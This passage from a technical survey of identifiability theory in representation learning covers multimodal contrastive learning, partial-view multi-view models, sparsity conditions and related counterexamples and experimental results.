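The first two factors are invertible matrices, so ∂k/∂ŝ is zero and c is a function of ĉ alone. Content of any dimension is then block-identifiable from unpaired domains. This is the proof of Timilsina and colleagues with the roles of the blocks exchanged, and the effect of inexact orthogonality changes sides as well. If the angles in the true model fall short of 90° by up to ξ, the same projection argument gives

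‖∂k/∂ŝ‖ ≤ sin ξ · ‖J_s · ∂ψ/∂ŝ‖ / σ_min(J_c)

so the error now falls on the content, and it is largest where content has only a faint effect on the data.

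## What can be recovered when each modality sees only part of the latent variables?

Matched observations need neither domain variability nor orthogonality, because they fix the value of the content, not just its distribution. But the theorems for paired views assume that one mixing function produced both observations from the same set of latent variables. This assumption suits a photograph and its augmented copy, but not two different *modalities*, such as photographs and captions. The angle of the lamp affects a photograph of a cup but not its caption, and the choice of words affects only the caption.

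### Separate mixing functions

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, give each modality its own mixing function and its own private variables:

x₁ = g₁(c, s, m₁) and x₂ = g₂(c, s̃, m₂)

Content c and style s have the same roles as before. The new blocks m₁ and m₂ are *modality-specific*. Each affects only one observation and is independent of all the other latent variables. For a photograph and its caption, c could be the object's shape, s its colour (which the caption gives only roughly), m₁ the lighting and m₂ the wording. Both mixing functions must be smooth and invertible but can otherwise be completely different.

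The analyst trains a separate encoder for each modality, with as many outputs as there are content variables, to minimise

L(e₁, e₂) = E‖e₁(x₁) − e₂(x₂)‖ − ½H(e₁(x₁)) − ½H(e₂(x₂))

This loss approximates symmetric InfoNCE, in which the encoders learn to find the right caption for each photograph and vice versa. According to the theorem, both encoders recover the content block at the minimum.

With a single mixing function, the proof evaluates one function h at two styles. Here there are two functions, h₁ = e₁∘g₁ and h₂ = e₂∘g₂, and the minimum requires

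h₁(c, s, m₁) = h₂(c, s̃, m₂)

for almost every pair. The right-hand side doesn't contain m₁. If m₁ varies while everything else stays the same, the right-hand side is constant, so h₁ cannot depend on m₁. By the same reasoning h₂ cannot depend on m₂. Style needs one more step, because s and s̃ are related. The new value of a style variable can fall anywhere near the old one, so s can move a little while s̃ stays where it is. The right-hand side is again constant, and h₁ cannot depend on s. What remains is h₁(c) = h₂(c), and the entropy terms prevent this common function from discarding content.

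The two encoders therefore map equal content to the same code, which is more than block-identifiability requires. Daunhawer and colleagues assume independence, but the argument only requires that m₁ can vary while the latent variables of the other observation stay fixed. To show that the encoders are invertible on the whole content space, their proof uses the same proposition by Zimmermann and colleagues as the 2021 proof. The doubt about that step for two or more content variables therefore applies here too, and to the other contrastive theorems below.

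Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated Gaussian latent variables, with a separate three-layer network as the mixing function for each modality. The last three columns give R² for predictions from the learned code:

| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence within blocks | Content influences style | Content | Style | Modality-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | no | no | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
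| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | no | yes | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last column are strong evidence that the code excludes modality-specific variables, because these are independent of content and encoding them would raise the score. The style scores are harder to interpret, because in the last two rows even a perfect content code would predict some style. In the third row, though, style is independent of content, so the score of 0.56 must come from style in the code. Daunhawer and colleagues explain that dependence among the content variables lowers their effective dimension and leaves the encoder with spare capacity. The encoder can use that capacity for style, which helps it match pairs because style is correlated between the two observations. Modality-specific variables are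 not correlated, so encoding them does not help.

### Images with captions

Multimodal3DIdent, a dataset built as a harder test, adds captions to the rendered scenes of Causal3DIdent. Image and caption always share the object's shape, which has seven values, and its position, which the captions describe with words such as "top" or "left". The object's colour is a style variable. The image shows a continuous hue, and the caption names the nearest colour in one of three palettes chosen at random, so the hue alone doesn't determine the name. The object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour are private to the image, and the choice among five types of phrase is private to the caption.

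The encoders captured shape and position well once the code had three or four dimensions. Larger codes also captured the object's colour. The image code left out most of the image-specific information, but a classifier could still predict the phrase type from the caption code with 48% to 80% accuracy, depending on the code's size. Guessing among five equally common types would give 20%.

Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous latent variables. The alignment step doesn't need that assumption, since rewording a caption leaves the image's code unchanged even when the wording is discrete, but the entropy step does. Everything in these captions is discrete, so the caption encoder can produce only finitely many codes, and their differential entropy is −∞ whatever they represent. The smoothed entropy estimate in InfoNCE stays finite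 but rewards more distinct codes, and encoding phrasing is an easy way to produce them. This may be why the codes retain some information about phrasing even though this worsens alignment.

### Any number of partial views

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows any number of views, each of which depends on its own subset of the latent variables. In its example, a patient's X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection.

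Their running example has six latent variables and four views:

x₁ = g₁(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄, z₅)

x₂ = g₂(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅, z₆)

x₃ = g₃(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄, z₆)

x₄ = g₄(z₁, z₂, z₄, z₅, z₆)

The content of a set of views is the latent variables they all depend on, so whether a variable is content or style varies with the set. For example, z₃ is content for views 1 and 2 but style for views 1 and 4, because view 4 does not depend on it.

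| Views | Shared content |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅ |
| 1 and 3 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ |
| 1 and 4 | z₁, z₂, z₄, z₅ |
| 2 and 3 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₆ |
| 2 and 4 | z₁, z₂, z₅, z₆ |
| 3 and 4 | z₁, z₂, z₄, z₆ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | z₁, z₂, z₃ |
| 1, 2 and 4 | z₁, z₂, z₅ |
| 1, 3 and 4 | z₁, z₂, z₄ |
| 2, 3 and 4 | z₁, z₂, z₆ |
| All four | z₁, z₂ |

The first theorem of Yao and colleagues shows that any one of these blocks can be recovered. The analyst trains one encoder per view in the set, with as many outputs as the block has variables. The loss is the sum of the distances between the codes of every pair of views, minus the entropy of each code. When the set contains all four views, the code from view 1 must match the codes from the other three. It cannot depend on z₃, because z₃ can change without affecting view 4. Views 2 and 3 rule out z₄ and z₅ in the same way, so the code depends only on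 z₁ and z₂.

This theorem drops the assumption that modality-specific variables are independent. Any latent variable may influence any other, provided that their joint density is positive almost everywhere. If z₃ were an exact function of z₁, it could not change on its own and the argument would fail. Each mixing function must also be invertible, so a view may omit a latent variable entirely, but any variable it includes must be exactly recoverable from it. A blood test that gives only a noisy reading of an infection would meet this condition only if the noise could also be determined.

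Yao and colleagues present the earlier two-view models as special cases, which seems to require treating the two views' styles, s and s̃, as separate latent variables. This works if style always changes between views. If a style variable stays the same in some pairs, s and s̃ have no joint density, so the theorem does not strictly cover such augmentations, which the 2021 theorems allow.

All views must also describe the same item. Yao and colleagues leave open how to combine views from studies of different patients, where the shared variables may take different values in each view.

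### One encoder for each view

Recovering every block in the table with this theorem would take 28 encoders, because each of the four views belongs to seven sets and needs a separate encoder for each set. The number of encoders grows exponentially with the number of views. A second theorem needs only four encoders, one per view, but adds three components to the training.

The first is a *view-specific encoder*, which has one output for each latent variable behind its view, so every encoder in the example has five outputs. The second is a *content selector*, a list of zeros and ones that picks out the outputs for a given set of views. For view 1, the selector could be (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) in the comparison with view 2 and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) in the comparison with view 3. Training aligns only the selected outputs.

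A selector of all zeros would achieve perfect alignment, so the theorem requires a solution that selects as many outputs as possible among those with the lowest loss. Views 1 and 2 share four variables, and an invertible encoder cannot turn these into five independent outputs that all agree across the views, so the maximum is four. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how many variables each set of views shares, but must still know how many latent variables generate each view.

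The third component is a *projection*, a function that maps the encoder's outputs to the unit cube before the loss measures their entropy. Without it, maximum entropy would force the outputs to be independent. If the latent variables are age and blood pressure, which are correlated, no code with one output for age and one for blood pressure can be uniform on the unit square. The projection can remove the correlation before the entropy is measured, while the encoder's outputs keep it. The entropy term then ensures only that the encoder loses no information.

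Finding the best zeros and ones for the selectors is a hard optimisation problem, so Yao and colleagues suggest relaxing them to continuous values or tuning the block sizes instead. In one experiment with two images and a caption from Multimodal3DIdent, they supplied the correct selections, and a single training run matched the results of both earlier methods, one for image pairs and one for images with captions.

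### Rules for combining blocks

Suppose that training has recovered two blocks, C₁ and C₂. Yao and colleagues give three rules for deriving others, which they call identifiability algebra.

| New block | Independence that the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Intersection: variables in both | None |
| Complement: variables in C₁ but not in C₂ | The complement is independent of the intersection |
| Union: variables in either | The intersection and the two complements are mutually independent |

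The intersection rule follows the same logic as the first theorem: the two recovered blocks are treated as two views, and their shared content is their intersection. For example, combining {z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅} from views 1 and 2 with {z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄} from views 1 and 3 gives {z₁, z₂, z₃}, which is also the content of views 1, 2 and 3. In general, the intersection of two such blocks is the content of all the views involved, so the rule saves training but recovers nothing that could not be recovered from a larger set of views.

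If z₃ is independent of the pair (z₁, z₂), the complement rule can isolate z₃ by removing {z₁, z₂} from {z₁, z₂, z₃}. The same step can isolate z₄, z₅ and z₆, but it cannot separate z₁ from z₂, since every view depends on both.

For a single variable, the rule rests on the rank argument for one-dimensional content. A learned variable that is independent of z₁ and z₂, and that together with them determines z₃, must preserve or reverse the ranks of z₃. The argument breaks down for larger complements, and so does the rule. Suppose that views 1 and 2 depend on a number a and on a pair b = (b₁, b₂), that view 3 depends on a but not on b, and that b is standard Gaussian and independent of a. Views 1 and 2 share {a, b}, and all three views share {a}, so the rule implies that b is block-identifiable. But the rotated pair

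b̂ = R(a)·b

is also standard Gaussian and independent of a. The mixing functions of views 1 and 2 can both undo the rotation, because both take a as an input, and view 3 doesn't change at all. The data therefore cannot distinguish b from b̂. This is the style-dependent rotation again, with shared content in the role of style.

The condition for the union, by contrast, appears stronger than necessary. Concatenating the two recovered blocks already gives a code that contains exactly the information in their union. This code includes the shared variables twice, but a second encoder can compress it to the right size, and this requires no independence assumption.

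### Shared by at least these views, or by exactly these views

*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical prediction from several kinds of measurement, distinguishes two meanings of "shared". The content shared by *at least* a given set of views includes variables that other views also depend on, while the content shared by *exactly* that set excludes them. In the four-view example, views 1, 2 and 3 share at least {z₁, z₂, z₃}, but only z₃ is shared by exactly those three. No variable is shared by exactly two views, so the exact block is empty for all six pairs, even though each pair shares four variables.

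The theorem of Yao and colleagues recovers the "at least" blocks. Zhu and colleagues use that result and add a proof that the views alone cannot determine the "exactly" blocks. In the example, replace z₃ with

z₃′ = z₃ + z₁

Views 1, 2 and 3 depend on both z₁ and z₃, so a new mixing function for each can subtract z₁ from z₃′ to recover z₃. View 4 doesn't depend on z₃, so all four views are unchanged. The set {z₁, z₂, z₃′} carries the same information as {z₁, z₂, z₃}, but z₃′ is not a function of z₃ alone.

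More generally, an exact block can absorb any variables that a larger set of views shares. Zhu and colleagues note that restrictions on the latent distribution can reduce this ambiguity. For example, if z₃ is independent of z₁ and z₂, a learner can reject z₃′ because it is not. The rotation above shows that independence does not remove the ambiguity completely for exact blocks of two or more variables. A model that reserves separate outputs for what two instruments share and what three instruments share can therefore capture the right information in total but divide it arbitrarily between those outputs.

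### How well single variables come apart

If different pairs of views share different variables, repeatedly intersecting the shared sets can in principle isolate single variables. Yao and colleagues tested this on two image datasets, MPI3D (objects moved by a robotic arm) and 3DIdent (rendered scenes). For each image they made a second view by changing a random subset of the latent variables. They compared their method with Ada-GVAE, an earlier autoencoder-based method, using the DCI disentanglement score, which is 1 if each learned coordinate helps to predict only one true variable.

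| Method | MPI3D | 3DIdent |
|---|---|---|
| Ada-GVAE | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Both methods have identifiability guarantees for this setting, so theory doesn't explain the difference. Yao and colleagues suggest their method does better because it doesn't reconstruct the image, which is difficult for complex scenes. Even so, scores of 0.42 and 0.30 are far from the separation the theory allows.

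### Partial sharing with a generative model

Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, recover shared blocks without a contrastive loss. They fit a model of the same form as the true one, in which each modality depends on some of the latent variables and the variables influence one another through a causal graph. Their first theorem shows that the variables shared by each subset of modalities can be recovered as a block.

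In return, the theorem restricts dependence much more than Yao and colleagues do. It allows causal influence only from shared variables to modality-specific ones. For example, an infection that affects both a scan and a blood test may influence a variable specific to the scan, but that variable must not influence the infection. Modality-specific variables in overlapping modalities must also be independent given certain shared variables, and similar conditions apply to variables that different groups of modalities share.

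Benhamza and colleagues also describe their conditions on the mixing functions as weaker, because these functions need only be injective, so a modality may have more measurements than latent variables. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because they also require that the Jacobian have full column rank and that the data go to infinity whenever the latent variables do. Together, these conditions make each mixing function smoothly invertible on the set of data it can produce, which the earlier theorems already assume for images.

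A second theorem recovers every variable separately, including the modality-specific ones, by assuming a sparse causal graph. If a learned variable mixes two true ones, it usually has the causal links of both, so the learned graph has more links than the true one. A learner that prefers sparse graphs can reject the mixture. Only links between modalities with no shared variables count, and every modality m must have a partner k such that no modality shares variables with both. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when there are only two modalities and they share variables, as with the images and captions of Multimodal3DIdent, or to the four views of Yao and colleagues. It also requires causal links between the two partners, since otherwise mixing their variables could not add any.

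In simulations with two, three and four modalities, the method reached an R² of 0.96, 0.88 and 0.88, compared with 0.88, 0.80 and 0.80 for the method of Yao and colleagues. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is a better test of the second theorem because it matches learned and true variables one to one. The new method's MCC was 0.76, 0.63 and 0.69, and the older method's was 0.78, 0.62 and 0.70. On Multimodal3DIdent, the new method scored 0.81 and the older one 0.82. Overall, the method with a guarantee for single variables has not yet recovered them better than the method with a guarantee only for blocks.

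### Aligning many modalities at a lower cost

Comparing every pair of modalities becomes expensive as their number grows. Ten modalities form 45 pairs. Some methods avoid this by aligning every other modality with a fixed one, such as images, but they may miss what the others share among themselves. Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, yet distinct*, propose AnchorNCE, which aligns each modality's code with the average of all the codes. For M modalities with codes e₁, …, e_M and average a, the loss approaches

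(1/M) · Σₘ E‖eₘ − a‖² − λ·H(a)

as the number of negatives grows, where λ is a weight that the analyst chooses. The number of distances now equals the number of modalities. Nothing is lost in the alignment term, because of an identity for averages:

(1/M) · Σₘ ‖eₘ − a‖² = (1/M²) · Σ ‖eₘ − eₙ‖²

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs m < n. Ten distances to the average therefore contain the same total disagreement as 45 distances between pairs.

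Vo and colleagues prove that encoders minimising this loss recover the content shared by all modalities. When alignment is perfect, every code equals the average, so the argument for two modalities applies to any pair. The same encoders minimise both terms, so λ affects the result only when training does not reach the minimum. The theorem covers codes in a unit cube, but the loss used in training scales each code to length 1.

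The more efficient method assumes a narrower model than that of Daunhawer and colleagues. It omits style variables that reappear in another modality with changed values, and it requires every latent variable to be either common to all modalities or private to one and independent of the rest. The theorem therefore doesn't cover variables that only some modalities share, such as z₃ in the four-view example. It also doesn't establish an advantage over a fixed anchor, because perfect alignment with one modality would make all the codes equal too.

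In experiments with video, sound and text, AnchorNCE performed about as well as GRAM, a method whose computation grows with the square of the number of modalities. On the MSR-VTT dataset, AnchorNCE ranked the right video first for 52.9% of text queries, compared with 52.6% for GRAM. On ActivityNet, the figures were 56.5% for AnchorNCE and 59.3% for GRAM.

Vo and colleagues also tested image search with misleading captions, each made by replacing one word of a correct caption. Their method ranked a misleading caption first for 7% to 11% of images, compared with 23% to 30% for a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On the original captions, fine-tuned CLIP was more accurate (58.6% against 50.7%). The two losses have essentially the same guarantee for two modalities, so these differences come from something the theorems do not cover.

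### What content common to all modalities leaves out

Keeping only what all modalities share can discard information needed for a task. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three medical measurements. All three depend on a variable unrelated to a disease, and the first two also depend on a variable that the disease raises. Even a perfect encoder of the content common to all three therefore cannot help with diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues instead use separate blocks for what all modalities share, what pairs share and what is specific to one modality, and they train the encoder so that every measurement can be reconstructed from its code. Exact reconstruction guarantees that the code retains the measurements' evidence about the disease, even if the division into blocks is not unique.

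Retaining the evidence did not make it usable in their simulations. To find hidden disease states without labels, the method fits Gaussian clusters to the latent variables and corrects for how each hospital selects its patients. It was tested in two versions of the simulation, with patient selection the reverse of that in training. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 and 0.83 with the true latent variables as input, but 0.12 and 0.31 with learned codes.

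The codes retained the disease state. On data without the selection effect, a classifier trained with labels scored 0.87 and 0.83 from the codes, close to the 0.90 and 0.86 it reached from the true variables. An invertible function can preserve all the information in a block but still distort Gaussian clusters into shapes the method cannot use. The measurement site also changed in the test data, so Zhu and colleagues could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the distortion.

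## When can style, or single variables inside a block, be recovered too?

An encoder that allows exact reconstruction retains the style, but it may mix style with content. For example, if it outputs ĉ = c and ŝ = s + c, a decoder can recover s by subtracting ĉ from ŝ, but ŝ itself still depends on content. Recovering style separately, or splitting a block into single variables, requires more than alignment and reconstruction.

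### What alignment cannot separate

As shown earlier, an encoder that gives both views in a pair the same code discards every style variable that changes between them. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (Eastwood, von Kügelgen et al., 2023) reports this effect on images of coloured shapes. With a standard contrastive loss and weak augmentations, a linear predictor could still predict style from the code with an R² of 0.75. Raising the weight of the alignment term until paired codes nearly coincided reduced this to 0.08, while the R² for content stayed at 1.0.

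The lost information may be needed later. Colour is a nuisance when recognising cups but helps tell flowers apart, and whoever trains the encoder often does not know which task it will be used for.

Alignment also cannot separate the variables inside a block. An encoder that outputs c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ agrees across views just as well as one that outputs c₁ and c₂. Two style variables that always change in the same pairs cannot be separated either, because no pair holds one fixed while the other changes. When different pairs share different variables, intersecting the shared blocks can separate them. Otherwise, the learner needs another kind of information.

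### Independence between shared and private variables

Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, add a statistical independence constraint to alignment. They use Daunhawer and colleagues' model without the style block, so the shared content c and the private blocks m₁ and m₂ are independent of one another. Each encoder is invertible and has a shared part ĉ and a private part m̂. Training makes the shared parts agree across views and makes m̂ independent of ĉ. They prove that agreement is enough to recover c, and that adding the independence constraint recovers the private blocks too.

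The second theorem holds when each private block is a single variable. In that case, m̂ can only preserve or reverse the ranks of m, by the earlier rank argument for one-dimensional content. The code s + c is ruled out because its distribution shifts with c.

For larger private blocks the theorem is false, for the same reason as the complement rule. If m is a standard Gaussian vector in the plane, the encoder can meet every constraint with the output

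m̂ = R(a·c₁)·m

The published proof holds m̂ constant while ĉ varies, which independence allows, and concludes that the derivative of m̂ with respect to content is zero. But the relevant derivative holds the true m constant, and it is not zero because m̂ rotates as c₁ changes.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on images of car models, with the type of car as shared content and the viewing angle as private. To enforce independence, they trained two extra networks to find correlated functions of the shared and private codes, and trained the encoders to remove those correlations. Combining the shared code of one car with the private code of another gave an image of the first car from the second car's angle. Without the independence term, the private code sometimes also carried over the car's type or the camera's height. The private code had two outputs, so the theorem does not explain this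 success.

They also bound how much private information leaks into the shared code when the data are finite, which few papers in this field attempt. For networks with bounded weights, the bound on the average squared derivative of ĉ with respect to m includes an error that reflects the limits of the network. The rest of the bound shrinks like N^(−1/3) with N samples, so halving that part takes eight times as much data.

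Real data often violate independence. Timilsina and colleagues note that illumination depends on an object's geometry, and that biological variation can depend on a cell's state. If a single private variable m depends on content, the constraint leads the encoder to output the rank of m among items with the same content. For example, if animals' colour depends on their species, the encoder would output how dark a hare is relative to other hares rather than its actual darkness.

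### Holding one augmentation fixed at a time

Standard augmentation draws new settings for every transformation in both views. Eastwood and colleagues instead build several types of pair, each of which keeps the settings of at most one transformation. With colour distortion and rotation there are three types:

| Colour setting | Rotation setting | What the two views share |
|---|---|---|
| different | different | content |
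| same | different | content and colour |
| different | same | content and rotation |

Each type of pair has its own encoder, which learns to give both views the same output. The colour encoder could do this by copying the content, so the loss also rewards high joint entropy across all the outputs. The outputs are independent when this entropy is at its maximum, so the colour encoder cannot repeat anything that the content encoder encodes. The rank argument then implies that its output must be a function of colour alone.

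The theorem requires each transformation to change only one style variable. Eastwood and colleagues mention this restriction in a footnote to one step of the proof, but it is essential, because a rotation that depends on content also makes this method fail when a style block has two or more variables.

The theorem also requires content and all style variables to be independent after augmentation. This holds if an augmentation replaces the style with a random value. Ordinary colour distortion shifts the existing colour, so colour still depends on content, and a lemon tends to stay yellower than a plum. Eastwood and colleagues call this dependent case "arguably the most realistic setting" and consider it infeasible to recover the style variables there. They conjecture that the method finds the part of style that does not come from content. The rank argument supports this conjecture if the style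 variables are independent of one another given the content, because each encoder then outputs an image's rank among images with the same content.

In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they grouped the augmentations into spatial ones (crops and flips) and ones that affect appearance (colour, greyscale and blur). The final code did better on a set of 13 other tasks, but it lost some ImageNet accuracy when they trained a contrastive model from scratch. However, practitioners usually take features from an earlier layer, where training from scratch made the results worse and fine-tuning hardly changed them. The earlier layer also remained about 20 percentage points ahead of the final code. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because each group of augmentations changes many variables at once.

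### Recorded noise strengths

These methods separate style variables but leave content as a block. Smith separates the content variables by letting them fluctuate. Each source image has a stable mean for every content variable, and each augmented view scatters around it. A sprite's position, for instance, may jitter from view to view while its average position stays the same. The experimenter draws a set of strengths t for each source image, records them and uses them for all its views. The strengths control the variance of each content variable:

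log Var(cⱼ | image) = aⱼ + bⱼ·t

Smith calls the slopes bⱼ the *variance fingerprint* of variable j.

A lemma explains why the strengths must vary. Suppose the fluctuations are Gaussian and independent, with the same variances for every image. Let Σ be the diagonal matrix of these variances and Q any rotation. The mixture

ĉ = Σ^(1/2)·Q·Σ^(−1/2)·c

rescales the variables to variance 1, rotates them and undoes the scaling. Its covariance is again Σ, so the data cannot rule it out, just as they cannot rule out a rotation when Gaussian domains differ only in their means.

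The learner can rule out a mixture of c₁ and c₂ when the ratio of their variances changes between images. Suppose the variances are σ₁² = exp(t) and σ₂² = exp(2t), and the mixture consists of (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2, which have covariance (σ₁² − σ₂²)/2. For an image with t = 0, both variances are 1 and the covariance is zero. For an image with t = 1, the variances are 2.72 and 7.39 and the covariance is −2.34, so the learner can reject the mixture. If both variances doubled instead, their ratio would stay the same, and there would still be a rescaled mixture that the learner could not reject.

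By Smith's theorem, every content variable is recoverable up to order, scale and shift if all fingerprints differ. Variables with equal fingerprints are recoverable only as a block. The theorem assumes that the fluctuations are Gaussian and independent given the source image, that the image means vary in every direction of the content space, and that every mean can occur with every strength. The proof compares images with equal strengths but different means. Their true log density ratio is a linear function of the content, while the ratio in a learned model could be quadratic. A quadratic function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian only if its quadratic part is zero, so the quadratic part must vanish and the learned content is a linear function of the true content. Independence at every strength then rules out mixing between variables with different slopes, and a single strength is enough if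 the slopes differ.

In simulations with four content variables and nonlinear mixing, the MCC rose from 0.78 without variation in strength to nearly 1.00 with it. Smith then used small images of simple shapes, with augmentations that shifted a shape horizontally, shifted it vertically or zoomed. The learner received the strengths but had to work out which augmentation affected which output. In this table, the R² comes from predicting the three factors from the whole code:

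| Standard deviation of the strengths | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Moderate variation rearranged the information into separate coordinates without adding or removing much. The collapse in the last row may come from the stronger variation itself or from the larger shifts it produced, since the average squared shift became 7.4 times as large. In rendered scenes with three hues, Smith gave pairs of outputs equal fingerprints. Each pair predicted its own hue with an average score of 0.50, compared with 0.14 without variation, so the blocks separated only partly.

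The method depends on augmentations that target known factors, and it fails when one operation changes two factors in proportion. For example, if zooming is the only augmentation that affects the sizes of a cup and its shadow, the method can't separate the two sizes.

### Sparse influences on the observed variables

Some restrictions on the mixing function g can make latent variables identifiable without pairs or an auxiliary variable. One such restriction limits which latent variables affect which observed variables, that is, which entries of the Jacobian of g are zero everywhere. In 2022 Zheng and colleagues proved that independent latent variables are component-wise identifiable under a condition called *structural sparsity*. For any two latent variables, each must affect some observed variable that the other does not. The learner looks for a model with independent latent variables that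 fits the data and has as few non-zero entries in its Jacobian as possible.

The following pattern, where × marks a non-zero entry, meets the condition:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | × | × | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | × | × |
| x₃ | × | 0 | × |

The observations x₁ and x₃ share only z₁, x₁ and x₂ share only z₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only z₃. Suppose a model replaces z₁ and z₂ with two mixtures of them. Then x₂, which depended on z₂ but not z₁, depends on both mixtures, and so does x₃, which depended on z₁ but not z₂. The number of non-zero entries rises from six to at least seven, so the learner selects the true model.

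This pattern does not meet the condition:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | × | × | 0 |
| x₂ | × | × | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | × |

Every observation that depends on z₁ also depends on z₂. The rotated-Gaussian map can mix the two while keeping them independent and leaving the pattern of zeros unchanged, so sparsity recovers {z₁, z₂} only as a block.

The first pattern does not guarantee recovery by itself. Applying Darmois's construction to x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn gives independent variables y₁, y₂ and y₃. Then x₁ depends on y₁, x₂ on y₁ and y₂, and x₃ on all three, which again makes six non-zero entries. But y₁ is the rank of x₁ and mixes z₁ with z₂. The theorem excludes this solution only through a further assumption, which in effect rules out zeros that arise from cancellation. When y₂ changes alone, z₁ and z₂ both change, and their effects on x₁ cancel exactly. Zheng and colleagues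 expect the assumption to hold almost always, but Darmois's construction produces this cancellation at every point.

When the true model and Darmois's solution have the same number of non-zero entries, adding observed variables can leave the true model with fewer. With two different observed variables for each row of the first pattern, the true model has 12 non-zero entries and Darmois's solution has 15.

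*On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) gives a related condition for linear mixing when the learner uses only covariances and sparsity. Any two columns of the pattern must differ in more than one entry. Rotating two columns makes both non-zero wherever only one of them was, but the right angle can also turn one shared non-zero entry into zero. If the columns differ in only one entry, the rotated matrix can therefore be as sparse as the original.

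Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, extended the theorem to data with more observed than latent variables, where the condition is easier to meet. Suppose each observed variable depends on each of ten latent variables with probability one half. Then the probability that a given observed variable depends on zₖ but not on zⱼ is one quarter. With ten observed variables, an average of about five of the 90 ordered pairs of latent variables have no such observed variable. With 40, the chance that any pair lacks one is below 0.1%. Zheng and Zhang found the same trend in random patterns and argue that photographs, with millions of pixels and perhaps a dozen latent variables, should meet the condition.

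Pixels do not depend on the latent variables at random, though. Both papers show results on drawings of triangles that vary in rotation, width, height and grey level, and the learned variables appear to match these four. Structural sparsity cannot explain this result, because it fails for these images. An entry counts as non-zero if the pixel depends on the variable anywhere in the latent space. Any pixel that depends on rotation lies inside the triangle at some angles, so it also depends on the grey level. The same problem arises for the colour and size of a cup that may appear anywhere in a photograph.

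Zheng and Zhang also consider data in which some variables change across domains and may depend on one another, while the rest are independent and keep their distribution. Their theorem first separates the two groups as blocks, then uses sparsity to split the unchanging block, which domain changes alone cannot do. The first step relies on a domain variability condition that no finite number of domains can satisfy when style has a density. Sparsity can sometimes separate the blocks even when this condition fails. For example, if x = (c₁, c₂, s), the true Jacobian has three non-zero entries. The style-dependent rotation makes each of the first two observations depend on all three learned variables, which raises the count to seven.

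### Diverse influences without zeros

When several microphones stand close together, every voice reaches every microphone and the Jacobian has no zeros. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) allows such dense mixing and lets the latent variables depend on one another. Its condition is on the rows of the Jacobian, each of which lists how strongly one observed variable responds to each latent variable.

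With two latent variables, each row of the Jacobian is a point in the plane. The points must lie inside a diamond whose corners are on the axes, and they must reach far enough towards those corners that the smallest convex polygon around them contains the largest ellipse that fits inside the diamond. A further condition limits where the polygon and the ellipse may touch. The learner fits an autoencoder that maximizes the volume spanned by the Jacobian's columns while keeping the sum of absolute values in each row below a fixed limit.

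To see why this discourages mixing, suppose the rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the limit is 1. A model that rotates the latent variables by 45 degrees has rows such as (0.71, 0.71), whose absolute values sum to 1.41. Dividing all its rows by 1.41 to meet the limit halves the area that its columns span, so the unmixed model scores higher.

The condition requires at least two observed variables for each latent variable, because one must increase strongly as the latent variable increases and another must decrease strongly. Raw pixels don't meet the condition when the latent variable is a lamp's brightness, since turning up a lamp makes no pixel darker. All the rows then lie on one side of the origin, so their polygon cannot contain an ellipse centred at the origin.

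### Comparing classes that contain different concepts

The dependence of latent variables on class labels can also be sparse. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025), the latent variables are called concepts, and each class influences only some of them. In the paper's example, the class "shark" involves the concepts predator, sleek body and ocean, while "turtle" involves ocean and shell. The concepts must be independent given the class, and learning favors models with few links between classes and concepts.

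Comparing two classes separates the concepts that only one of them has from all the concepts of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles therefore isolates shell, but recovers predator and sleek body only as a pair. Separating those two requires another class that has one but not the other. If two concepts occur in exactly the same classes, as wings and feathers might, no comparison can separate them.

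The earlier example with three Gaussian domains, where the data allowed a 45-degree rotation of style, shows why sparsity helps. In the true model, domain B changes one style variable relative to domain A, and domain C changes the other, so there are two links between domains and variables. In the rotated model, both domains change both variables, so there are four. A learner that minimizes the number of links therefore picks the true model.

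The theorem takes derivatives of the concepts with respect to the class variables, so it treats those variables as continuous. Ordinary class labels are discrete, and the theorem does not directly cover them. The theorem also needs the assumption about cancellation from the 2022 theorem. Recovering concepts that no class influences, such as lighting, requires a separate sparsity condition.

### What each route asks for

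| Source of information | What the data collector must supply | What must be true of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Matched pairs | Content is independent of the private variables, and each view has only one |
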